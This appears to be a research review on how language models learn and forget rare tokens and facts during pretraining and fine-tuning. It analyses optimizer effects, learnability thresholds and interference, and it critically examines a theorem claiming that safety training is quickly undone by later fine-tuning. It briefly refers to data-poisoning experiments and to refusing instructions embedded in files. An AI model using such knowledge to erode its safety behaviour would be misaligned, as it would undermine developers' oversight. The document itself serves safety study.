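For each test token, the researchers fitted a smoothed curve to its surprisal during training. The token's age of acquisition is the training step, on a logarithmic scale, at which the curve first falls halfway from chance to its lowest point. If the lowest point is 3.6 bits, the model acquires the token when the curve falls to 9.6 bits. This measures learning time relative to the model's best performance on that token, which may not be very good.

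Forgettability is the sum of the curve's rises, each measured from a low point to the next peak. A curve that falls to 4 bits, climbs to 7 and then falls to 3 has a forgettability of 3 bits, even though the model ends up predicting the token better than at any earlier point.

Chang and colleagues then tested how well six simple features of the text predict each measure. The first was the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. The second was its 5-gram probability, which is how likely the token is after the four tokens before it, based on counts from the training data. The other four were the length of the preceding text, how common the words in that text were, the variety of contexts the token appears in, and the token's part of speech. The researchers added the features to a linear regression one at a time, so each row below shows only what a feature explains beyond the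 ones above it.

| Feature | Variance explained in age of acquisition | Variance explained in forgettability |
|---|---|---|
| Log-frequency of the token | 76% | 8% |
| 5-gram probability | less than 1 point more | 15 points more |
| The other four features | about 2 points more | about 4 points more |
| Total | 78% | 27% |

Frequency and 5-gram probability explain some of the same variance, and this procedure assigns that shared variance to frequency. Even so, frequency explains only 8 percent of the variance in forgettability.

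### Why frequent words come first

Part of the strong link between frequency and age of acquisition comes from how age of acquisition is defined. A language model learns how common each word is before it learns which contexts the word appears in. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty English words, so a model that has learned only word frequencies gives it a surprisal of about 4 bits, well past the halfway mark for acquisition. A token that occurs once in a million gets about 20 bits, which is worse than chance, so the model can acquire it only after learning something about its contexts. Kunstner and colleagues likewise found that the loss on rare classes can rise at first, even in a linear model.

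The models' generated text shows the same order. After 100 steps, 99.8 percent of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 percent of their completions contained the phrase "of the first", and by 10,000 steps they were mostly writing coherent sentences. Their predictions were closest to single-word frequencies at around step 1,000, and later to the frequencies of word pairs, then triples, and so on up to sequences of five.

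Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same sequence in transformers, the standard design, and in two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Their paper, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, covers more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' word predictions. Larger models moved further away from plain frequency during training. The study tracked which statistics the predictions resembled but did not measure when models learned individual rare words.

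In the largest measurement of individual tokens, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and released the loss curves of a million tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed nearly flat, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the drop as its learning time. On average, rarer tokens had later drops. Tokens in code and reasoning text were also learned late, as were tokens that the model could predict only with a long stretch of preceding text.

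The drops had much the same shape whether they came early or late, so predictions of a rare token seem to improve later rather than slowly from the beginning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a token only after it has learned every pattern that the prediction depends on, so the slowest pattern sets the learning time. If so, a model can also learn to predict a common word late when the context calls for a rare pattern. Their result can't be compared directly with Chang and colleagues' 76 percent, because Wang and colleagues report average learning times for groups of tokens with similar frequencies, which hides the variation within each group.

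If examples of a behavior are too rare, a model can also fail to learn it at all. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, as they learned to compare two entities. All four first relied on how frequent the entities were and then on their position in the text. The 32-billion-parameter model switched to a correct method after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The two smaller models never did. Ordinary text contains few examples of such comparisons, and small models trained on artificial data also failed to learn the correct method when the share of relevant examples was below a threshold. A larger model can apparently learn from a share of examples that is too small for a smaller one.

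### How much of the delay comes from the optimizer

Adam evidently shortens the delay in learning rare tokens without removing it. It behaves much like sign descent, which removed the delay in the two-weight model, but the models that Chang et al. and Wang et al. trained with Adam still learned rare tokens late.

Plain gradient descent does much worse than Adam, and Kunstner and colleagues ran several experiments to find out why. The gap remained when they used the entire dataset at every step, so it can't be due only to small random batches that often contain no examples of a rare word. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, helped somewhat, and so did fixing the overall length of each step, but neither helped the rare classes as much as switching to sign descent. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved plain gradient descent, as expected if their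 low frequency is what holds it back.

They also proved how large the difference can be in a simplified case, where all the inputs in a class are identical and different classes have nothing in common. After training for a time t, the loss on a class is roughly

gradient descent: loss ∝ 1 / (frequency × t)

sign descent: loss shrinks exponentially with t, at a rate that does not depend on frequency

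With gradient descent, a word that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setting favors sign descent because each class has its own weights.

Kunstner and Bach show why a falling average loss can hide this problem. In their model of word prediction, the number of steps that gradient descent needs to reduce the loss to a fraction ε of its starting value grows as

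steps ∝ d^(1 − ε)

where d is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 words and ignoring constant factors, halving the loss takes about 180 steps, while cutting it to a tenth takes about 11,000. The early progress is cheap because it comes from common words. The advantage of sign descent also depends on the long tail. If word frequencies fell off much more steeply than they do in real text, gradient descent would cope better with large vocabularies.

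Models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, learn rare associations faster than models trained with Adam. Adam evens out the changes to individual weights, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of weights. The gradient for a matrix can be split into independent directions, and the strongest directions tend to reflect the most frequent associations in the data. Muon gives all the directions equal strength before it updates the weights.

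*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum on made-up biographies, using a 160-million-parameter model. The most frequent of the 32,768 entries had 196,608 training questions, while half had six each. All three optimizers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the frequent entries. On the rare ones, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned fastest and most evenly. Muon also reached a lower overall loss than Adam on ordinary web text, including in a 700-million-parameter model, but the researchers tested rare entries only in the smaller model.

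Their theory helps explain why Adam still leaves a delay. In a one-layer model, Adam can learn all associations equally fast if each has its own weights, as in the two-weight model. When associations share weights, Adam can learn some much more slowly than others. After one step large enough to make the best-learned association almost certain, the probability of the worst-learned one can shrink toward zero as the number of associations grows. Muon brings all associations to nearly the same probability whether or not they share weights. The proof assumes that the associations are orthogonal, and Wang and colleagues found that facts inside a Llama 3 model were close to orthogonal on average.

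*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) reports a related difference between Adam and Muon in a model with nine million parameters. As the researchers made the training data more unequal, a normalized measure of the loss's curvature rose from 1.63 to 2.38 with Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 with Muon. Sharp curvature makes large steps risky, which plausibly explains Adam's slower progress on unequal data, although the experiment did not measure the learning of rare words.

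These optimizer studies did not measure forgetting. If training stops at a fixed step, a faster optimizer should leave rare responses with larger margins, and the two-weight model implies that these responses would then survive more interference. This prediction still needs to be tested by giving models from both optimizers the same later training.

### Late learning says little about later loss

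Chang and colleagues found that tokens with a later age of acquisition had only slightly higher forgettability, although the relationship should be strong if models lose first what they learn last. The correlation between the two measures was 0.14, so either one accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in the other. Noise is not the main reason the correlation is so low, because both measures were fairly consistent between training runs, with correlations of 0.84 for age of acquisition and 0.79 for forgettability.

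Models learn rare tokens later and also forget them somewhat more. If frequency were the only link between late learning and forgetting, the percentages in the table would imply a correlation of about 0.25 (√0.76 × √0.08). The actual correlation is lower, which suggests that, among equally frequent tokens, those learned later had slightly lower forgettability.

Tokens that the model never properly learned may explain some of this. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were in both the earliest-acquired 1 percent and the 1 percent with the lowest 5-gram probabilities. For 89 percent of them, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps and then rose and fluctuated substantially. Almost none ever got more than 5 percent better than chance. The model had hardly learned these tokens, even though their surprisal curves look like early learning followed by forgetting.

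#### When a better model looks forgetful

Surprisal on unseen text can rise because the model has improved. Suppose a test passage contains the typo "in the the". A model that has learned only word frequencies gives the second "the" a surprisal of about 4 bits. As the model learns that "the" hardly ever follows itself, the token's surprisal rises, and so does its forgettability. Chang and colleagues make the general point that such a change can bring the model's predictions closer to real text while making one token less likely.

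This helps explain why 5-gram probability predicts forgettability better than frequency does. The word in the example is extremely common but very unlikely in that position. When a model moves from relying on word frequencies to relying on longer patterns, it assigns less probability to words that are unusual in their context, whether or not they are rare overall. For a safety behavior such as the refusal at step forty, the corresponding measure would be how often the training data pair that response with that setting, rather than how often the response occurs overall.

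Some rises in surprisal reflect a real but temporary loss. Chang and colleagues identified 269 tokens that had very high forgettability but were predicted very well at the end of training. For 92 percent of them, surprisal had jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. The final tokens of multi-token words were also unstable. For example, "lane" had high forgettability in "fastlane", the name of a piece of software, where the model has to continue a common word in an uncommon way.

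These losses came mostly from changes that every run went through at a similar stage, so the model is unlikely to have forgotten a token because the word had not appeared for a while. The text came in a different order in each of the five runs, so a long gap between two appearances of a rare word would have fallen at a different point in each. Yet a token's curve in one run typically resembled its own curve in another run more closely than it resembled 99.93 percent of the other tokens' curves.

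As with the forgetting events in image classifiers, all of this happened while the training data stayed the same. The low correlation is therefore good evidence against a general rule that late learning leads to early loss during pretraining, but much weaker evidence about fine-tuning.

The study also used a small model by current standards. Chang and colleagues note earlier evidence that larger models forget less of their training text, but it is unclear whether this applies to rises in surprisal on unseen text. The larger study of token learning does not settle this. Its curves could slope upward or downward, but each had only one main transition, so they would poorly describe a token that the model learned, lost and learned again. The researchers also do not report how such losses vary with frequency.

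### Learning order and forgetting order in fine-tuning

A more direct test is to train a model against answers it already knows and see which it loses first. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas did this with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, on tasks such as answering science questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every question had two possible answers, and most tasks had up to 1,000 training questions.

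The researchers fine-tuned the model in three stages, first on the correct answers, then on answers chosen at random for each pass, and finally on the correct answers again. The random answers moved the model's confidence in the correct answer toward one half. The forgetting times come from the second stage and the learning times from the third, so the learning times measure how quickly the model relearned an answer. The researchers chose this design because the pretrained model could already answer many of the questions, so they could have learned little about the order of learning from the first round of fine-tuning.

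They counted an answer as learned on the first pass where the model's confidence in it reached 0.6, and as forgotten on the first pass where it fell to 0.6 or below. Confidence here is the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Preliminary tests with other thresholds gave similar results. They left out questions that the model never learned or never forgot, and then any task with 100 or fewer questions left.

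Across the remaining tasks, the model consistently tended to forget last what it had learned first, but the tendency was weak. Zhang and colleagues suspect it was weak because fine-tuning adapts the model to a task format but teaches it few new abilities. The order of learning may then depend more on the model's starting state than on each question's difficulty. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations could still pick out the correct answers after the random-label stage.

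The filtering may also have affected the result, because leaving out the answers that the model never forgot narrows the range of forgetting times. The relationship across the full set of questions would be stronger if the model had learned those answers early, and weaker still if it had learned many of them late.

Two other findings fit poorly with the simple account that slim margins and similar data cause forgetting. Tasks on which the model was less confident did tend to suffer more from random labels, as that account predicts, but within a task, confidence did not predict which answers the model would lose. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately, while its answers about whether one sentence follows from another became close to random. Tasks with quite different subject matter can evidently interfere with each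 other, so a developer cannot reliably tell from the topic of new training data which older behaviors are at risk.

Because every question appeared once per pass, the experiment did not test whether rarity itself makes a model forget sooner.

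## Rare facts: how often a fact must recur to be kept

Researchers can control how often a language model is trained on a fact by making the fact up. For example, a model can learn about the fortieth government of Mars only from passages that the researchers add to its training data. They can then record every exposure and measure what the model loses before the next one. The two-weight model had no such losses, because nothing changed the rare weight between its examples.

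### Inserting invented facts into pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining saved copies of OLMo, an open language model, on its original data with 120 short articles about invented people, places and institutions added. Forty articles appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical words, and 40 appeared ten times in a new paraphrase each time. Repeats were 100 steps apart. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps. Each step used about 4.2 million tokens.

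Each article had 15 test sentences with the endings removed. Five were copied from the article, five were reworded, and five required the model to combine several statements. After each training step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model assigned to each correct ending.

The log-probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure, then fell until the next one. It rose most for the copied sentences and least for those that combined statements. The first exposure raised it most, and later exposures raised it by roughly equal amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model.

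To track the losses, the researchers calculated how much of the total gain was left some time after the last exposure:

retained = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

This fraction starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model is back where it began. It fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

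retained(t) = a · log₁₀(τ / t)

The decay constant a is the fraction of the gain lost each time t grows tenfold, and τ is the time at which none of the gain is left. For the larger model partway through pretraining, a was 0.25 and τ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, with exact repetition and copied test sentences. The model would therefore keep 60 percent of the gain after 100 steps, 35 percent after 1,000 and 10 percent after 10,000.

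Chang, Park and colleagues call this a power law, but strictly it is a logarithmic decline. Under a true power law, the effect of an exposure would never disappear completely. Under the logarithmic decline it would reach zero, but only after about 17 times as many steps as the 1,500 that followed the last insertions.

### The learnability threshold

Suppose a fact recurs every T steps and each exposure adds a gain g. Just before the next exposure, the most recent gain is T steps old, the one before it 2T steps old, and so on. If the gains add up and fade independently, the total that remains is

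total = g · a · [log₁₀(τ/T) + log₁₀(τ/2T) + log₁₀(τ/3T) + …]

where the sum stops once a gain is older than τ. If T is longer than τ, the sum has no terms, and every exposure starts from nothing. Chang, Park and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. A fact that recurs less often than that never accumulates, however long training lasts. With the figures above, the sum gives these totals:

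| Steps between exposures | Exposures in 1.5 trillion tokens | Fraction of one gain left at the next exposure | Total left, in units of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,600 | 0.60 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 360 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 25,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Well above the threshold frequency, the total is roughly proportional to how often the fact appears. Near the threshold, the total falls much faster than the frequency does, so a fact must recur far more often than the threshold requires before the model can state it. The outcome depends on the spacing of exposures as well as their number. In this calculation, fourteen exposures spread over 1.5 trillion tokens leave nothing, while in the experiment, ten exposures 100 steps apart produced a clear gain.

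In this account, the model fails to learn rare facts because it forgets them between exposures. Because all the repeated articles had the same spacing, the experiment cannot show whether the decay constant also depends on rarity, which would make rare facts fade faster even once learned.

The threshold is still a hypothesis. Chang, Park and colleagues did not insert facts at intervals longer than τ, and they measured probabilities rather than whether the model could produce the answer. They expect the threshold to vary with the number of related facts in the data and with whether other text contradicts the fact.

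### Batch size, paraphrase and the stage of training

When the researchers cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the threshold τ fell by a factor of 37, from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Most of this drop is because the smaller batch meant 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. Measured in steps, τ fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. But a fact's spacing in the data is measured in tokens, so with small batches the fact must appear much more often to be kept. Each exposure did raise the probability more in the smaller batch, probably because one article made up a larger part of the update.

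Exact repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrase, even on the reworded sentences, but those gains faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the measurements. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. Paraphrase did not always slow forgetting, though. For copied sentences, the larger model's decay constant partway through pretraining was 0.21 with paraphrase and 0.25 with repetition, but the smaller model's decay constant at a similar stage was slightly higher with paraphrase, at 0.26 against 0.24. The two methods differed little with the small batch.

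They also found that a model does not get better at absorbing new facts as pretraining goes on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that it gets worse, in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They inserted a slightly modified version of the same invented articles while training OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts. Later checkpoints learned less from the articles, and their scores on six general tests fell more. These checkpoints also relied on a narrower set of internal memory units. When the researchers boosted the inactive units in the final checkpoint, it learned more and forgot less. The two results do not conflict directly, because the first study continued training on the original kind of text, while Kim, Lee and colleagues moved to a new domain, which is closer to fine-tuning.

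### When thousands of exposures are not enough

A threshold may have causes other than forgetting between exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the share of biographies. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing at shares from 10 to 25 percent, and its accuracy began to climb only above 30 percent. With four times as many biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30 percent and reached 80 percent at a share of 40 percent.

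Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost none. That is one exposure every 170 million tokens, an interval hundreds of times shorter than the 105 billion tokens that Chang, Park and colleagues estimated for their larger model. A much smaller model may forget faster, but forgetting seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

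Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. Storing one more bit about a fact that makes up a fraction f of the data lowers the average loss by about f. The model could instead use that capacity to predict web text slightly better. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A · M^(−α), then one more unit of capacity spent on web text is worth A · α · M^(−α−1). A model that minimizes its loss should store the fact only if f is larger than this, which gives

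threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with the predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Three families of public models showed a similar trend on questions about real facts, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for each fact's frequency. The theory assumes that training has already found the best use of the model's capacity, so it does not describe what happens during training.

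A model can therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer distinct ones. When the researchers removed half of 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the training data the same, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent of the biographies, accuracy stayed near zero. Adding a compact version of each fact, which takes fewer tokens to repeat, also helped.

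These results seem to conflict with the poisoning experiments, in which 250 documents were enough even when their share of the training data varied widely. A likely reason is that all 250 documents taught the same association, while each biography taught something different and competed with the others for the model's capacity.

### Frequency in ordinary training data

Real facts follow the same broad pattern. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo checkpoints on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. After 400,000 steps, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was weak after 10,000 steps but strong after 30,000.

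The researchers also looked for the number of documents that best separated facts the model recalled from facts it did not. In English it was 108, or about one document per 16 billion tokens, which is well inside the learnability threshold estimated from the invented articles. This is only a rough check, because the cutoff classified 82 percent of the English facts correctly, and assuming that the model recalled every fact would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

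The model still got many facts right in languages where they were rare, 209 in Arabic and 238 in Korean. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. The transfer was limited and mostly involved names and answers from a small set, such as continents.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted mentions more exactly. They labeled every mention of a person, place or thing in Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions such as "the team", and then trained models on the text. They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had gained or lost since the last test. The model both gained and lost more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. Still, it learned about 8 percent of the facts with one to ten mentions and lost about 5 percent of those with more than a thousand.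 The paper concludes that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets.

The higher losses do not show that frequent facts are more fragile, because the model knew far more of those facts and could therefore lose more. The percentages appear to count losses against all the facts in a frequency group. Comparing fragility would require the losses as a fraction of the facts the model knew at the start of each interval.

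Other factors also matter. Facts about countries and facts about religions had their biggest gains in different parts of training. Among facts mentioned more than a thousand times, those the model got right were more often stated with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or description. The model may learn little about a subject from text that never names it.

### Never learned, or learned and lost

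Average scores don't show whether a model never learned a fact or learned it and lost it. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) points out that a change in accuracy equals the fraction of questions newly answered correctly minus the fraction newly answered incorrectly. A two-point rise might come from gaining two points and losing none, or from gaining 22 and losing 20.

A model can also lose an individual fact during training and later partly recover it. *LensLapse* (2026) traced a fact whose answer is "Tokyo" through 38 checkpoints of one model. "Tokyo" first became the top answer at step 8,000, lost that place for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and had partly recovered by step 143,000. It was the top answer at only ten checkpoints. A test at step 32,000 would have suggested that the model had never learned the fact.

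Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tracked what models learned and forgot during continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further on new text. They trained three models on updated Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places and asked ten questions about each after every pass through the articles. A person or place counted as acquired when average recall reached 60 percent, and as forgotten when it dropped below that. The models repeatedly acquired and forgot those that had appeared often in the original pretraining. They seldom acquired the rare ones, and never acquired several of them.

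The 60 percent threshold exaggerates the difference between frequent and rare entities. At OLMo's best checkpoint, average recall had risen by 7 points for frequent entities and 9 points for rare ones. The gains were also nearly equal in the other two models. But in OLMo the frequent entities started at 49 percent and the rare ones at 33, so a similar gain moved more of the frequent ones past the threshold. It also left them close to the threshold, where a small drop counts as forgetting. The study is good evidence that models end up with lower recall of rare entities, but weak evidence that the same training improves that recall less.

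Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model for 100 passes on the main articles alone. Recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, while the training loss fell and levelled off.

A model can also hold part of a fact without being able to state it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for the code numbers of medical terms. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers was correct. When they fine-tuned the model on 800 codes, it learned the latent ones after an average of 2.9 passes and the others after 11.4. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the abilities to recognize and recall a fact emerge at different points in training. Some facts that look unlearned may therefore be partly learned, and a little more training could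 enable the model to state them.

The same is true after forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first 19. They examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. In the median case, it kept 69 percent of the rise in log-probability that training on the fact had produced. The later training had not erased the fact, though the model could no longer use it in an answer.

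### What later training does to facts a model knows

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether survival depends on how the model learned the fact or on what came afterwards. They taught each of 24 facts either through one statement in two fixed formats or through 24 varied examples, and did the same for the ten facts that followed:

| Training for the original fact | Training for the later facts | Correct answers about the original fact |
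|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statement | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statement | 7.8% |
| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

How the model learned the original fact made no clear difference, but the format of the later training made a difference of about 38 points, even when the later facts were the same. Repeated training on single sentences may change how the model answers questions in general, which would fit the finding that much of the forgotten information was still in the model. The researchers also tried forcing the weight updates for different facts to overlap less in direction. This cut the already tiny overlap by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on the earlier facts, so interference in a real network evidently involves more than this measure of overlap.

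Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found more severe forgetting when they trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, the model's knowledge of the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. It forgot more when there were more new people. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the early drop.

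The model had been making confident wrong guesses about people it had never seen, and correcting a confident error takes a large update, as in the two-weight model. The attention patterns, which route information about a name to where the model needs it, stayed stable during fine-tuning. The damage seems to have been in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations. Fine-tuning on only some of the original people caused no such collapse, so the damage came from learning new associations rather than from merely leaving out old ones.

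Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did find that, among 43 codes their model knew before fine-tuning, it was more likely to get a code wrong at some point if that code was missing from the new data. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if later training on similar material erodes whatever it does not refresh. None of these fine-tuning experiments compared the loss of common and rare facts after first making sure that the model knew both equally well.

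### How far a refusal resembles a fact

Learning other facts barely helps a model learn an arbitrary one. Knowing where a thousand people were born does not reveal where the next one was. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned their model on one set of codes and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It got only 5.8 percent of them right at any point. Common refusals, however, can help a model learn rare ones, so relevant examples can appear much more often than refusals in long tasks do.

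Models use shared attention patterns to recall even arbitrary facts. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, models formed these patterns during a long plateau, before they learned anything about individuals. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, apparently because examples about the frequent people helped build patterns that also worked for the rare ones. But the models then took longer to learn the rare people's details. Common refusals could help a model learn rare ones in the same way, but it might still need rare examples to learn that an instruction inside a file deserves the same scrutiny as one from a user.

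A model can fail to learn even a general skill if too small a share of its training data teaches it. Gu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the task of calculating the slope of a line between two points. The coordinates were random, so the model had to learn a general method rather than memorize answers. It still failed when slope examples made up less than a certain share of the training data, and it improved abruptly above that share. A model can learn a rare kind of refusal below such a threshold only if more common examples use the same skill.

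Later training on harmless tasks can also directly contradict a rare refusal. Ordinary text never contradicts the invented articles' claims about Mars's fortieth government, so the later data disturbed those facts only incidentally. The experiments on facts may therefore overstate how many examples a refusal needs and understate how quickly contradictory later data can undo it.

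## Is safety training lost first because its dataset is small? The elasticity theorem

Developers pretrain a language model on trillions of words and then teach it safe behavior from a dataset that is smaller by several orders of magnitude. If later training erases the effects of the smaller dataset first, all safety behavior is at risk. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to prove that this happens. Alignment here means training intended to make a model behave as its developers want, including safety fine-tuning.

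Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" to mean an aligned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. They divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior when developers try to align it. Rebound means that an aligned model tends to return to that behavior quickly when trained in the opposite direction, and faster the more alignment training it has had. They formally define a model as elastic if some simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment took, can bring it back to within a small distance of where it started.

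*Language Models Resist Alignment* won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and researchers have since used its theory to explain why fine-tuning weakens safety. The paper's central theorem supports this explanation less strongly than their use of it suggests.

### Prediction as compression

A compression program that uses a model's predictions can store each token in about as many bits as the token's surprisal, so better predictions make the compressed file smaller. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same task as training it to compress text.

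Ji and colleagues use this to express how well a model fits a dataset. The compression rate is the length of the compressed data divided by the original length, so lower is better. To compare datasets, they subtract the rate for a code that treats all responses as equally likely:

normalized compression rate = compression rate − log M

M is the number of responses that the model can tell apart. The elasticity theorem represents a dataset as a tree in which every path from the root is a response and every branch has a probability. It assumes that a model learns only the top layers of the tree, and that a larger model learns more layers.

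Dataset size enters when a model trains on several datasets. The tree for the combined data gives each response an average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by size:

P(response) = sum over datasets of (share of the dataset) × P(response in that dataset)

### The theorem and the springs

The theorem concerns one model fitted to three datasets together: a very large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set, and a fine-tuning set that is smaller still. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. In the revised paper, as the fine-tuning set grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens while the fit to the pretraining data improves, and the sizes of the two changes are related by

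change in alignment fit ≈ k × change in pretraining fit

up to a constant factor. The changes are thus inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, and fine-tuning adds 0.1 bits per token to the cost of storing the alignment data, the cost of storing the pretraining data changes by only about 0.0001 bits per token.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, it stretches by 0.05 millimeters when the weak one stretches by 5 centimeters. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the stretch corresponds to the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and the dataset, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions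 are:

force ∝ dataset size × change in divergence

The spring analogy applies only to the sizes of the changes, because both springs get longer, whereas in the revised theorem one fit worsens and the other improves.

The 2024 version of the theorem stated that the fit to both datasets worsens, and it assumed that their contents were unrelated. But it defined the normalized rate with the opposite sign, as log M minus the compression rate, so the increases it derived would mean better compression, not worse. The revision corrects the sign and, according to Peking University's project page, adds the assumption that the pretraining data consist of three equal parts, one resembling the alignment data and another resembling the later fine-tuning data.

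### What happens in the mixture

A small example shows why the revised theorem holds. Suppose the pretraining set has a million examples each of kinds A, B and C. The alignment set adds 3,000 examples of kind B, so k is 1,000. Later fine-tuning adds 300 examples of kind C.

| Data in the mixture | Share of kind B |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 33.333% |
| Pretraining and alignment | 33.400% |
| Pretraining, alignment and fine-tuning | 33.397% |

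The alignment data tilt the mixture slightly toward B. The fine-tuning data dilute B, which worsens the fit to the alignment data, and bring the mixture closer to equal thirds, which improves the fit to the pretraining data. As the theorem states, the fit to the alignment data worsens much more than the fit to the pretraining data improves.

Both effects are tiny, however. The 300 new examples undo only about a twentieth of the shift that the 3,000 alignment examples produced. The thousandfold ratio arises because the fit to the pretraining data hardly changes, not because the alignment data lose their influence quickly. In this example, the change in the alignment fit shrinks roughly as 1/k and the change in the pretraining fit as 1/k². The proof of the 2024 version contains the same scaling. So the theorem does not establish elasticity as Ji and colleagues define it, which requires a small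 dataset to undo the effect of a much larger one.

The mixture in the example also bears little resemblance to real alignment. If a model's behavior depended only on each dataset's share of the data, adding 3,000 examples to three million would barely affect it. Safety fine-tuning changes behavior a great deal because it comes later and the model trains only on safety data during it. Any fine-tuning that follows has the same advantage over safety training. The theorem leaves out the order of training because it assumes the model is fitted to all the data together.

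In the two-weight model, the rare refusal was lost only because the new harmless task was trained after it. Training on both together would have preserved the refusal, whatever their shares of the data.

Another difficulty is that the tree gives probabilities to whole sequences and does not separate a request from the response to it. Suppose conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request make up one in 1,000 documents. Identifying a document as one of these takes about 10 bits. If new data halve their share, it takes about 11, and the compression rate gets worse. But the assistant can still be exactly as likely to refuse when it gets a harmful request. The fit to safety data can therefore get worse, in the theorem's sense, without any change in what the assistant does.

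The proof also assumes that response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more likely than most, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. They also assume that the parameters are large, which makes the tail of rare responses light.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem compares whole datasets and doesn't cover a rare kind of example within one. The 2024 version does let the larger dataset represent the main objective of alignment and the smaller one a secondary objective, so one might apply the theorem to refusals in chat and refusals at step forty of a long task. But those two datasets would not be independent, because the two kinds of refusal have much in common.

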